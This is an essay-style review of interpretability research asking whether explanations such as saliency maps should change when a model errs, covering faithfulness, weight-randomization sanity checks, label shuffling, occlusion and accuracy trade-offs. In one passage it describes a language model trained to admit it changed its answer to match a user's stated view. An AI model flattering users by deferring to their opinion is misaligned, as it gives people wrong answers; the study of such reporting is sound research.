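# Should a model's explanations change when the model gets the answer wrong?

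## What it would mean for an explanation to track a model's behaviour

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or the next word, through a long chain of simple arithmetic. The numbers that govern this arithmetic are called weights, or parameters. They start out random, and training gradually adjusts them until the outputs on a large set of examples are close to the desired ones. After training, the weights usually stay fixed. The network's internal activity consists of the many intermediate values, called activations, that it computes between input and output. These differ from one input to the next.

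Engineers choose the training procedure, but training sets the weights, and the finished network is just a very long list of numbers. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out what a network has learned and why it behaves as it does. It produces heatmaps (also called saliency maps or attribution maps), which score each part of an input by its importance to the output, and circuits, which are small subsets of the network's components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism behind a behaviour. Some methods attach a short verbal description to a pattern of activations, and language models can write out reasons for their own answers. All of these are explanations, meaning outputs of an interpretability method that are meant to show how a model produced its behaviour. Explanations differ in depth. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026)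 points out that a heatmap indicates which parts of the input matter but not how the network uses them.

### Faithfulness and correctness

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately represents the computation that produced the output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), the usual reference for this idea, distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to a person. It also argues that researchers should treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because explanations lose information by simplifying, and there is nearly always some input on which an explanation is wrong.

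A model's output is correct when it agrees with the true answer. Correctness depends on the world as well as on the model, since whether "wolf" is the right label for a photograph depends on the animal in it. Correctness is easy to confuse with faithfulness because some authors use "correctness of an explanation" to mean faithfulness. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), a study of systems that cite retrieved documents in support of their answers, describes the two ideas as entangled in the research literature.

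An explanation can be informative about the world and still misdescribe the model. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives an example using health records of 25,535 people. A simple model predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. One standard method of dividing credit for a prediction among the features gave body mass index none. Another, which takes account of correlations between the features, gave it some. That credit reflects a real pattern in the population, but the model made its predictions without body mass index.

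The opposite case is a faithful explanation of a poor reason. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained language models to disclose in their written reasoning when a hint in the prompt had changed their answer. In one example, the user asked whether it had been wrong to eat a husband's last doughnut and added that they thought the answer was no. After training, the model wrote that it would otherwise answer "Yes" and was changing its answer to fit the user's view. Hase and Potts count this as a success and say they are agnostic about what counts as good evidence. Deference to the user may well lead to wrong answers, but the written reason is still an accurate report of what changed the answer.

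### A wolf and a husky on snow

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

Suppose, then, that a classifier receives just two features, snow and pointed ears, each 1 if present and 0 if absent. It computes

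score = 3 × snow + 1 × ears

and outputs "wolf" if the score is above 2, otherwise "husky". For a sum like this Chen and colleagues give the attribution of each feature as its weight times its distance from a baseline value. With a baseline of 0, meaning "absent", a photograph with both snow and ears gets an attribution of 3 for snow and 1 for ears. The table applies this to two photographs, first with the original weights and then with the weights changed to 0.5 and 1.

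| Weights (snow, ears) | Photograph | Attributions (snow, ears) | Score | Output | Right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 | wolf on snow | 3, 1 | 4 | wolf | right |
| 3, 1 | husky on snow | 3, 1 | 4 | wolf | wrong |
| 0.5, 1 | wolf on snow | 0.5, 1 | 1.5 | husky | wrong |
| 0.5, 1 | husky on snow | 0.5, 1 | 1.5 | husky | right |

Under the original weights, the two photographs have the same attributions, although one answer is right and the other wrong. The new weights change the attributions on both photographs, and the right answer becomes wrong and the wrong one right. The attributions depend on the weights and don't show whether an answer is correct. No better method could show this here, because the classifier does the same arithmetic for both animals. In a real network, the photographs would differ in thousands of pixels and so in their activations, and some of those differences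 might happen to correlate with whether the answer is right. But a faithful explanation need not show such a difference if the model did not use it.

We can check the attributions by ablation, which means removing part of an input or a model, or replacing it with an uninformative value, and seeing how the output changes. Setting snow to 0 lowers the score by exactly 3, from 4 to 1, and flips the output to "husky". Setting ears to 0 lowers the score by only 1, and the output stays "wolf". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends asking how the prediction would change if a feature were forced to its baseline, as the natural question for debugging.

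The attribution depends on the replacement value. If half of all photographs contain snow and the replacement value is that average, 0.5, the attribution for snow drops from 3 to 1.5. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) uses three kinds of replacement: values from another example, averages over many examples, and constants learned by an optimiser. Ablation can also mislead because it may produce an input unlike any in the training data. And if a model has two routes to the same output, blocking one may change nothing, even though the model was using it.

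Complications like these are one reason measures of faithfulness disagree. Two common measures use ablation. The first deletes the parts an explanation marks as important and scores the explanation higher if the model's output changes a lot. The second keeps only those parts and scores the explanation higher if the output changes little. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that these two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

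### Four comparisons

Researchers have used at least four different comparisons to test whether explanations change with a model's behaviour, and a faithful explanation must meet a different requirement in each.

If some or all of a trained network's learned weights are replaced with random values, a faithful explanation for the same input must change, because the network now computes something different. An explanation that stays the same did not depend on what the network learned. This is the reasoning behind the first randomization test, by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a method that scrambled the weights into a meaningless pattern would also give a new result for every network.

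When two trained models differ in capability, a faithful explanation must represent what each one uses, but it need not look more sensible for the better one. Which model is better depends on the test. If every wolf in a collection stands on snow and no husky does, the classifier with weights 3 and 1 classifies every photograph correctly, while the one with weights 0.5 and 1 outputs "husky" for all of them. On the two photographs in the table, each classifier gets one right. Each classifier's attributions for a given photograph are the same whichever collection the photograph belongs to.

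Ribeiro and his co-authors found that explanations could help people pick the better of two models. They trained two classifiers to tell Christian from atheist writing, after removing many misleading features from the second one's training data. The first scored higher on the original test set, 94.0% against 88.6%, but lower on newly collected web pages, 57.3% against 69.0%. People who saw explanations of both mostly chose the second. They had some basic knowledge of religion, which presumably helped them see that an author's name or an e-mail header was a poor reason for the label.

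A third comparison is between inputs that the same model gets right and inputs it gets wrong. The explanation must represent what the model used each time, which may be the same in both cases, as with the wolf and the husky. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that wrong predictions should be open to interpretation "just the same as correct ones", and that tests of faithfulness should not use the correct answers, because those bring in human views of what the model should have done. Zhang and colleagues follow this rule when they score a circuit by whether it reproduces the model's own choice, even when that choice is wrong.

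Jacovi and Goldberg invented a heatmap that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it, because the highlighted punctuation would warn them of errors. The heatmap always changes with correctness, but it contains no information about how the model reached its answer.

Measurements on language models support the same conclusion. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) tested twelve models that write out their reasoning before they answer, on 7,186 problems. They planted a flawed argument for a wrong answer in the model's reasoning. A response counted as faithful if the reasoning and the answer were consistent both with and without the planted argument, and if the argument changed the conclusion of the reasoning or the answer. By this measure, a model that follows the flawed argument to a wrong answer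 is faithful, and one that drops it without saying so and answers correctly is unfaithful. After allowing for differences between models and tasks, the correlation between accuracy and faithfulness was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.31.

Planted arguments are an unusual source of error, so that figure alone would not settle much. But Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) reach a similar result in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* with another measure, which compares what each written step depends on with what the text presents as its support. They found only a weak or inconsistent association between unfaithfulness and wrong answers, although unfaithfulness at the final answer was associated with greater uncertainty.

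The last comparison keeps the model and the input fixed and changes only the label being explained. A classifier usually computes a score for every possible label, and a heatmap explains one chosen score, so a researcher can ask for the evidence for "wolf" and then for "husky" in the same photograph. In the two-feature classifier, whatever counts for one label counts against the other, so the attributions for "husky" have the opposite signs, −3 and −1. A faithful explanation must show this reversal, unless it displays only the size of each attribution, in which case the two maps should be identical. If each label has its own weights, the maps should differ as those weights do. A method that passes this test distinguishes the model's evidence for "wolf" from its evidence for "husky", but does not show which animal is in the picture.

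### Where the argument holds

The argument that valid explanations should track behaviour starts from the premise that a model's output is the result of its computation. A valid explanation represents that computation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that it "must track the computation actually used by the model". Different behaviour comes from different computation, which calls for a different representation, so the explanation should differ when the behaviour does.

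The first premise is true of any program, and the second is the definition of faithfulness. The claim that different computations need different representations needs a qualification, because every explanation leaves something out. If the classifier's threshold is raised from 2 to 5, it labels both snow photographs "husky", but the attributions remain 3 and 1. They describe the sum accurately but omit the threshold. So an explanation has to change only when the part of the computation it is meant to describe has changed.

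Different outputs for the same input imply different computation, unless the model picks its output partly at random, as language models often do. But Barez and colleagues note that two models with identical inputs and outputs may compute in radically different ways. The small classifier is an example. Changing its weights from 3 and 1 to 3 and 0 leaves the label the same for every combination of snow and ears, but lowers the attribution for ears from 1 to 0. Identical behaviour therefore does not guarantee identical explanations. This contradicts the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, which is one of the assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified in tests of faithfulness but did not endorse.

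With those repairs, the argument holds for differences in computation, but it does not extend to correctness. The classifier outputs "wolf" for both the wolf and the husky, so being right and being wrong are not two different behaviours. Some models may compute their wrong answers differently from their right ones, in which case a faithful explanation would also differ, but only a study of actual errors can establish that.

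The distinction matters to anyone who uses explanations to find faults. Shanklin and colleagues describe a developer who examines a wrong prediction to find the feature that misled the model. An unfaithful explanation would lead the developer to fix the wrong thing. A faithful one helps indirectly. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that it should let an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. Someone who knows the attributions 3 and 1 and the threshold of 2 can predict that a wolf on grass will score 1 and that the model will label it "husky". The observer recognises this as an error from their own knowledge of wolves.

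Ribeiro and his co-authors saw this in 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. The students first looked at ten of the bad classifier's predictions, eight of them right. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing explanations for the same ten photographs, 25 mentioned snow and three still trusted the classifier.

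## Heatmaps from image classifiers with randomized weights

A researcher can run a randomization test without knowing what the right heatmap looks like. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues applied it to the heatmap methods then in common use and found that some popular ones produced nearly the same heatmap for a trained network and one with randomized weights.

Their main network was Inception v3, trained to sort photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 categories. The right label was among its top five predictions for 93.9% of test photographs. They also trained two smaller networks to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, with accuracies of 99.2% and 98.7%, and others on small pictures of clothing.

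### How the methods score a pixel

For each pixel, the gradient measures how fast one label's score would change if the pixel's value rose slightly. In the two-feature wolf classifier, the gradient equals the weights in every photograph, 3 for snow and 1 for ears. The simplest heatmap displays the gradient itself. Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value, so snow gets 3 when it is present and 0 when it is absent.

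Both can miss a feature whose effect has levelled off. If a network is already certain of "wolf" once half the ground is white, whitening the ground further changes nothing, and the gradient there is close to zero even though the snow decided the answer. Integrated gradients deals with this by starting from a baseline image, usually black, and brightening it in small steps until it becomes the real one:

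attribution of a pixel = (its value − its baseline value) × its average gradient along the way

The attributions add up to the difference between the score for the image and the score for the baseline. A pixel with the same value in both gets an attribution of zero for any network.

Guided Backpropagation changes how the gradient is computed. Most units in these networks are ReLUs, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise. The gradient is computed backwards from the output through every layer, and Guided Backpropagation discards negative values at each ReLU. The resulting heatmaps are cleaner than those from plain gradients.

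GradCAM works on the last convolutional layer, whose output is a stack of coarse grids, each marking where in the image some learned pattern occurs. It averages the gradient over each grid to get that grid's weight, takes the weighted sum of the grids, and sets negative totals to zero. The result is a blurry patch over part of the image. Multiplying it by a Guided Backpropagation map gives a sharper version, Guided GradCAM. SmoothGrad averages any of these maps over many noisy copies of the image.

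### Randomizing the layers

Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights in two ways. In the cascading version, they randomized the layers one at a time from the output down to the first, leaving each layer random, which took 17 steps for Inception v3. In the other version, they randomized a single layer and left the rest intact. They drew the new weights from a bell curve around zero, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

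They used several measures to compare the heatmaps from before and after the weights were randomized. Spearman rank correlation orders the pixels in each map by score and compares the two orders. They computed it once with signed scores and once with absolute values, which treat a pixel that counts strongly against a label the same as one that counts strongly for it. For photographs, they also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch, and a measure based on the direction of edges. As a baseline for low values, they compared real heatmaps of 50 photographs with random noise, and every measure was within 0.005 of zero.

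Gradient and GradCAM maps changed as the weights were randomized. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM maps did not change in any network, no matter how many layers were random. One medical example used a larger network that estimated children's bone age from X-rays. Its Guided Backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from that of a copy with completely random weights.

Integrated gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. After several blocks of Inception v3 were randomized, the outline of a bird was still visible in their heatmaps, and SSIM and the unsigned rank correlation stayed high. But the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two methods that fully passed the test.

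### Shuffling the labels

The second test uses a trained network but shuffles the labels it learns from. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 0 might be labelled 7, and trained the network until its answers matched the shuffled labels for more than 95% of these images. Because the labels no longer had any relation to the images, the network could only memorise them, and it did no better than chance on new images. The researchers then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

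Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and GradCAM maps became more disconnected. Guided Backpropagation maps also changed, but most of the digit still had positive scores. In the integrated gradients and gradient × input maps, many signs flipped, but the shape of the digit remained. An analyst could mistake these maps for explanations of a working classifier.

The network trained on shuffled labels misclassifies nine in ten new digits, so this experiment comes close to testing whether a heatmap reveals errors. But the test is narrower, because it compares two networks with different weights rather than one network's right and wrong answers. A faithful heatmap of the network that memorised shuffled labels might still cover the digit, since the image contains nothing else.

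### Why some heatmaps resemble edge drawings

An edge detector marks sharp transitions in a picture without using a trained model, yet its output resembles several kinds of heatmap. The closest matches were Guided Backpropagation and its variants, which also changed least in the tests. Someone who sees the outline of a bird highlighted next to the label "bird" may take it for an explanation, even though the method would have produced an outline from any picture.

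Adebayo and colleagues analyzed the resemblance in a one-layer network. The network slides a three-by-three-pixel filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient for a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter positions covering it gave a positive output. In a patch of uniform sky, either all nine outputs are positive or none are, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge, only some are positive, so the gradient differs from that of the surroundings. This happens whether the filter is random or trained. The researchers cautiously suggest that something similar may hold for deeper networks.

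### Signs and the shape of the input

The cause is simpler for integrated gradients and gradient × input. Both methods multiply gradients by the image itself, and an image of a digit multiplied by random numbers still looks like the digit.

*Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, a 2018 workshop paper by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, reported that trained and random networks give similar explanations. Before the group's full study appeared, Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who co-invented integrated gradients, replied in *A Note about* that black pixels could produce such similarity on MNIST. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. With a black baseline, integrated gradients assigns these pixels a score of zero in any network, so they tie for the lowest rank in both maps when the scores are ranked by absolute value. Two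 unrelated lists of positive numbers reach a rank correlation above 0.8 if half the entries in each are replaced by zeros in the same positions.

When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the unsigned correlation dropped sharply after the output layer was randomized, then levelled off near 0.4. To find the source of the remaining correlation, they multiplied digit images by random vectors and compared the products, which had an average correlation of 0.424. The remaining correlation was therefore about what the image alone would produce. When they kept the signs and all the pixels, the correlation fell to 0.

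Integrated gradients passes the test on signed maps and fails on unsigned ones, and the full study's own signed correlations agree. Which version matters is still disputed, and depends on how the map is used. A program that reads the signed numbers gets information about the weights, whereas a person looking at a picture of their sizes sees mostly the digit. Sundararajan and Taly concede that people look at the pictures and that careless display can lose this information. They say they have shown only that the experiment failed to prove the method untrustworthy, not that the method is trustworthy.

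Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, measured the effect of the multiplication by leaving it out. On photographs, the SSIM between the original and randomized maps was almost half as high without it, and the maps began to look random from the third layer on. They recommend that users compare explanations with and without the multiplication.

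Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, kept the multiplication and added a competition between labels. They compute a gradient × input map for every label. A pixel with a positive score for the chosen label stays only if no other label gives it a higher score, and a pixel with a negative score stays only if no other label gives it a lower one. On a 19-layer ImageNet classifier, randomizing any layer left the map almost blank, so the method passed. They explain that if the gradients are random and there are *k* labels, a pixel survives with a probability of about 1/*k*, so nearly any random network will give a blank map. Passing therefore doesn't show that the pixels that survive in a trained network are the ones it used.

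### The choice of task and network

The digit is the only thing to highlight in an MNIST image. A random network that responds to its input at all may therefore produce a map of the digit, and a trained network may produce a similar map because the digit determines the correct label. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that this similarity comes from the task, and that ImageNet photographs may have the same problem because they often show a single centred object.

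They built tasks in which a trained network would have to use different parts of the image from a random network. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy. For the same picture, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the shape for one network and the digit for the other, and both maps differed visibly from that of a random network. In another task, they put two small photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. The trained network was right about 77% of the time. Its map highlighted only the espresso, while the random network's map highlighted both photographs.

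These examples refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation doesn't depend on the weights. They don't justify using it on the photographs and X-rays on which it failed, because there a user still sees the same picture whether or not the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld accept that explanations should depend on the model, but conclude that the test is too weak to choose between methods, since a method that fails on one task can pass on another.

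The results are different again for text. Kokhlikyan and colleagues tested integrated gradients on BERT, a language model they had further trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The explanations became dissimilar once the first layer was randomized, with or without the multiplier. A word enters such a model as a long list of numbers, and its importance is the sum of their scores. Positive and negative scores tend to cancel in the sum, and the list has no visible shape that could appear in the explanation.

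The network's design matters as well. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023), the outcome depended more on which of three object detectors was explained than on which of four heatmap methods was used. Guided Backpropagation did well on one detector, EfficientDet-D0, because that network contains no ReLUs. Without them, the method discards nothing and reduces to the plain gradient. On another, Faster R-CNN, randomization produced a checkerboard pattern in the maps. The pattern shifted across the image as more weights became random, but SSIM stayed high because the squares still resembled each other.

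### Occlusion gives a different ranking

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raised a more basic objection in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They noticed that methods that do badly under randomization do well under occlusion, a form of ablation in which the researcher covers parts of the image and watches the model's output. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) describe the usual form of occlusion in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*. The researcher removes regions in order, starting with the one the heatmap scores highest, and records how quickly the probability of the original prediction falls. Alternatively, the researcher starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the regions in the same order.

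In tests on three networks, Binder and colleagues replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with patches from a blurred copy. They compared the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients with Guided Backpropagation and several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output score among the contributing units, layer by layer, down to the pixels. Guided Backpropagation and several of the LRP variants clearly beat the three gradient methods on this occlusion test, although the gradient methods had looked better than Guided Backpropagation under randomization.

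Binder and colleagues concede that occlusion, like other forms of ablation, produces implausible inputs and depends on the choice of replacement. It may also favour heatmaps that trace outlines. Blurring a dog's contours would probably lower any competent classifier's score, so an edge map might do well without depending on the weights at all. In that case, the occlusion and randomization tests would disagree because they measure different things. But Binder and colleagues also show that randomization scores are a misleading measure of heatmap quality.

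### Why noise scores well

For a patch in the same place in heatmaps A and B, SSIM contains the product

[(2μ<sub>A</sub>μ<sub>B</sub> + C₁) / (μ<sub>A</sub>² + μ<sub>B</sub>² + C₁)] × [(2σ<sub>AB</sub> + C₂) / (σ<sub>A</sub>² + σ<sub>B</sub>² + C₂)]

Here μ is the average score in the patch, σ² is the variance of the scores, and σ<sub>AB</sub> is their covariance, which is positive when the two maps tend to be high at the same pixels. C₁ and C₂ are small constants. Binder and colleagues prove that if the averages stay fixed and the covariance is not negative, the expected absolute value of SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero. It is then at most

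C₂ / (σ<sub>A</sub>² + σ<sub>B</sub>² + C₂)

Suppose both maps have the same average and a variance of 0.04, and C₂ is 0.001. SSIM is then about 0.75 if the covariance is 0.03, and about 0.01 if it is zero.

The best result on this test is zero covariance, which should mean that randomizing the weights has changed the map completely. But a method that ignored the network and filled each map with new random numbers would also have a covariance of about zero, and would get a nearly perfect score. The noise comparison in the 2018 study had already shown values close to zero for random maps. That established the low end of the scale, but it also meant that a bad explanation could score just as low by being noisy.

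The gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, varying sharply between neighbouring pixels. Plain gradients and gradient × input may therefore score well partly because they are noisy. This may matter somewhat less for integrated gradients, which averages gradients over many images. Changing the measure doesn't help much, since Binder and colleagues prove similar results for rank correlation and for the mean squared difference between normalised maps.

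### What survives when the top layers are random

The cascading test starts at the output, so for most of its steps the lower layers still hold their trained weights. Binder and colleagues write the network as

f(x) = g(φ(x))

where φ stands for the intact lower layers and g for the randomized upper ones. If φ gives the same result whatever the value of some pixel, then f does too, for every possible g. Suppose that the lower layers of an animal classifier discard small ripples on water. No choice of weights further up can bring the ripples back, so a faithful heatmap must give them a score near zero before and after randomization.

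Binder and colleagues illustrated this with VGG-16, a 16-layer ImageNet classifier. They kept everything up to layer 12 and randomized the rest with five different seeds. In the LRP maps, the surface of a lake, skin and grass were unimportant for both the trained and randomized networks. But important features, such as facial features, a hat and the outline of a fish, also stayed important after randomization, which the argument about ignored pixels doesn't explain.

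They explain it by the size of the activations. Suppose the last intact layer has two equal-sized groups of units, and every activation in one is at least ten times as large as any in the other. Random weights centred on zero then multiply both. By their formula, if the strong group raises the next unit's input, the chance that the weak group raises it at least as much is at most about 3%. So regions that strongly activate the lower layers will usually still dominate the output, even though the output is now meaningless, and many explanation methods will rightly give those regions high scores.

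Networks with skip connections keep even more. In a ResNet, a connection carries the input of a block of layers past the block unchanged and adds it to the block's output. Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of a ResNet-34 and compared the scores for all 1,000 labels before and after. The scores were still significantly correlated, and the heatmap for the true label barely changed. LRP allowed them to split the map in two. The part that came through the randomized layer had changed a great deal, but the larger part that came through the skip connection was practically the same. As an approximation, the network computes

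A(x, random weights) + B(x)

and a faithful explanation has to keep the part that belongs to B. Randomizing a layer had changed the weights without changing the behaviour very much, so a heatmap that changed completely would have been the wrong one.

These arguments apply to networks that still have some trained layers, and less to the last step of the cascade, where every layer is random. In the 2018 study, Guided Backpropagation still gave the same maps at that step. A fully random network has no learned features to preserve, so the similarity must come from the image and the architecture.

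Binder and colleagues accept that randomizing the weights should change an explanation. They reject using the similarity score (SSIM) to rank methods that all change to some degree, and would keep it as "a binary test" of whether randomization has any effect. Under that test, an SSIM of 0.2 after randomization is no better than one of 0.4.

### Repaired tests and their use since

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024), by some of the same researchers, proposes two revised versions of the test. The smooth version reduces the effect of noise by averaging the heatmaps of 50 slightly perturbed copies of each image before the comparison. It also randomizes from the first layer upwards, so that no trained features remain below the randomized layers. Gradient-based methods did worse under this version because their SSIM rose strongly, while Guided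 Backpropagation's hardly changed. This supports the suspicion that noise had been helping the gradient-based methods. The gap between the best and worst methods narrowed only a little, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16.

The efficient version drops the comparison of maps. It sorts the pixel scores of a heatmap into bins and computes their entropy, which is high when the scores spread evenly over the bins and low when most of them fall into a few. The result is

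(entropy with random weights − entropy with trained weights) / entropy with trained weights

Hedström and colleagues expect a random network to give a less informative, and therefore more complex, heatmap, so a positive value is good. Under this measure, Guided Backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the opposite of the 2018 result. Maps of random numbers consistently ranked lower than they had in the original test, though in some settings LRP, GradCAM or SmoothGrad ranked slightly below them.

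The entropy measure has its own weakness, because it doesn't depend on where the scores are. If a heatmap highlights a dog's head with trained weights and an equally large patch of grass with random ones, its entropy stays the same and the result is zero, even though the map has changed completely. A result of zero therefore cannot show that a method doesn't depend on the weights.

Hedström and colleagues also checked whether each version of the test gives stable results under small disturbances and reacts to large ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the efficient version averaged 0.65 over their 16 combinations of network, images and heatmap methods, compared with 0.62 for the smooth version and 0.61 for the original. The improvement is modest. Every heatmap method they tried changed somewhat when the weights did, so all of them passed if any change counts as a pass.

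Randomizing weights has since become a routine test of explanations. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, lists it among the standard measures of fidelity and describes it as suitable for any kind of explanation whose similarity can be measured. New methods are also checked this way. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025), which introduces heatmaps for the distance between two items, reports rank correlations between the original heatmaps and those produced after shuffling the weights of four layers from the top, from the bottom and one at a time. Eleven of the twelve correlations lie between −0.18 and 0.30, but shuffling the fourth layer alone gives 0.92. The paper concludes that the maps depend heavily on the model. The eleven lower values support this, but the fourth layer evidently had little effect on the map.

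Researchers have adopted the efficient version partly because it needs only two heatmaps per image. *REPEAT* (2024) uses it for this reason, applying it to estimates of how uncertain an explanation is. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) includes it in a comparison of heatmap methods for satellite and aerial images.

In November 2026, Göller, Amjad and colleagues applied the original test and both repaired ones to 90 saved versions of image classifiers in *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, a study of how explanations vary with a model's accuracy. For GradCAM, all three scores were zero or very small for every version. On the original and smooth tests, a score near zero means that the map changed almost completely, which would normally count as a success, but Göller and colleagues attribute the values to the noise problem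 and conclude that these tests do not suit GradCAM. They also treat a lower score on the efficient test as better, whereas Hedström and colleagues, and *REPEAT* after them, treat a higher one as better. A method whose heatmaps became more complex when the weights were random would therefore pass under only one of these readings.

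## Heatmaps from trained models of different quality

Nobody would deploy a fully random network, because its poor accuracy would be obvious. People hope to use heatmaps to catch milder faults, such as poor training settings or a network that has learned to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. A network with one of these faults has still learned something, so its heatmaps may differ from a good network's much less than a random network's do.

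### Predictions and heatmaps as effects of the same causes

Before training a network, an engineer chooses its hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, the optimiser and the spread of the initial weights. If the random seed and the training data are fixed, these choices determine the final weights. The weights and the input image then determine both the prediction and the heatmap. Karimi, Muandet and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction*, therefore treat the prediction and the heatmap as two effects of shared causes, the hyperparameters and the image. They hold the image fixed, change a hyperparameter, and measure how much the prediction and the heatmap each change.

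They used an existing collection of 30,000 small networks for each of four image sets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Every network had three convolutional layers and 4,970 parameters, with hyperparameters drawn at random. The heatmap methods were the gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and GradCAM, and the researchers kept only positive scores. The effect of a change is

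effect = 2 − 2 exp(−γ‖a − b‖²)

where a and b are the two predictions, or the two heatmaps, and γ sets the scale. It is 0 if nothing changes and approaches 2 for very large changes.

Suppose that switching the optimiser has these effects on three photographs:

| Photograph | Effect on prediction | Effect on heatmap A | Effect on heatmap B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
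| 3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Method A's heatmaps change most where the prediction changes most, with a correlation of 1 between the two changes. For method B, the correlation is −0.19. Karimi and colleagues used a dummy explanation called Identity as an ideal. It repeats the prediction, so its correlation is always 1.

They sorted the networks into eight groups by accuracy and made comparisons within each group. For the gradient and integrated gradients, the correlation was higher in the more accurate groups but stayed far below 1. To estimate how much of the link runs through the prediction, they shuffled the predictions, recomputed the heatmaps to explain them, and subtracted the new correlation from the old. This difference should be large if the heatmap depends on the prediction, but it fell further short of Identity's as accuracy rose. For SmoothGrad and GradCAM, the hyperparameters mostly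 affected the heatmap directly, even though GradCAM had passed the 2018 randomization test.

Karimi and colleagues find this worrying because the best models are the most likely to be deployed. But Identity is a questionable ideal, because a faithful heatmap can change while every label stays the same, as the wolf classifier showed. If the prediction is just the label, this measure penalizes the heatmap for such a change. Accurate networks also tend to make the same predictions but may compute them differently, so the gap could widen even if the heatmaps were perfectly faithful. The networks were also weak by modern standards, with the top 1% on CIFAR-10 right only 50% to 57% of the time.

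Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, avoid the first problem by using ablation. They fine-tune each network on images with missing patches, so that its training data includes blank patches. They then blank out one patch of an image at a time, rank the patches by how much the score for the target label falls, and correlate this ranking with the heatmap's ranking. Because only the ranking counts, the results are comparable between networks. They too report a trade-off between accuracy and heatmap quality, this time on ImageNet.

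More accurate networks can also have heatmaps that make less sense to people. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) compares networks' heatmaps with maps from an online game in which people marked the parts of ImageNet photographs that identify the object. Agreement rose with accuracy up to a ResNet-50 trained to resist deliberately altered images, then dropped steeply. Linsley and colleagues attribute the drop to networks using features such as background textures. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that smoothing out fine detail by making the maps 16 times coarser does not remove the trade-off. So among the most accurate networks, someone who picked the one with the most human-looking heatmaps would tend to get a worse classifier.

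### Training a network to use the right region

If misplaced attribution is a symptom of poor generalization, attribution and generalization should improve together. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested this with masks that mark the region a network ought to use. One method, GradMask, penalises gradients outside the mask during training. Another, ActDiff, shuffles the pixels outside the mask and penalises differences between the network's activations for the shuffled and original images. A third trains the network on the shuffled images.

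The first experiments used artificial pictures of one or two crosses. In training, a small box in a bottom corner indicated the answer, and in testing its position was reversed. An ordinary network relied on the box and got every test picture wrong. The mask-based methods reduced this reliance, and networks whose heatmaps overlapped more with the crosses generally did better. The one exception was networks trained on shuffled images, which solved the task although their heatmaps still highlighted the box.

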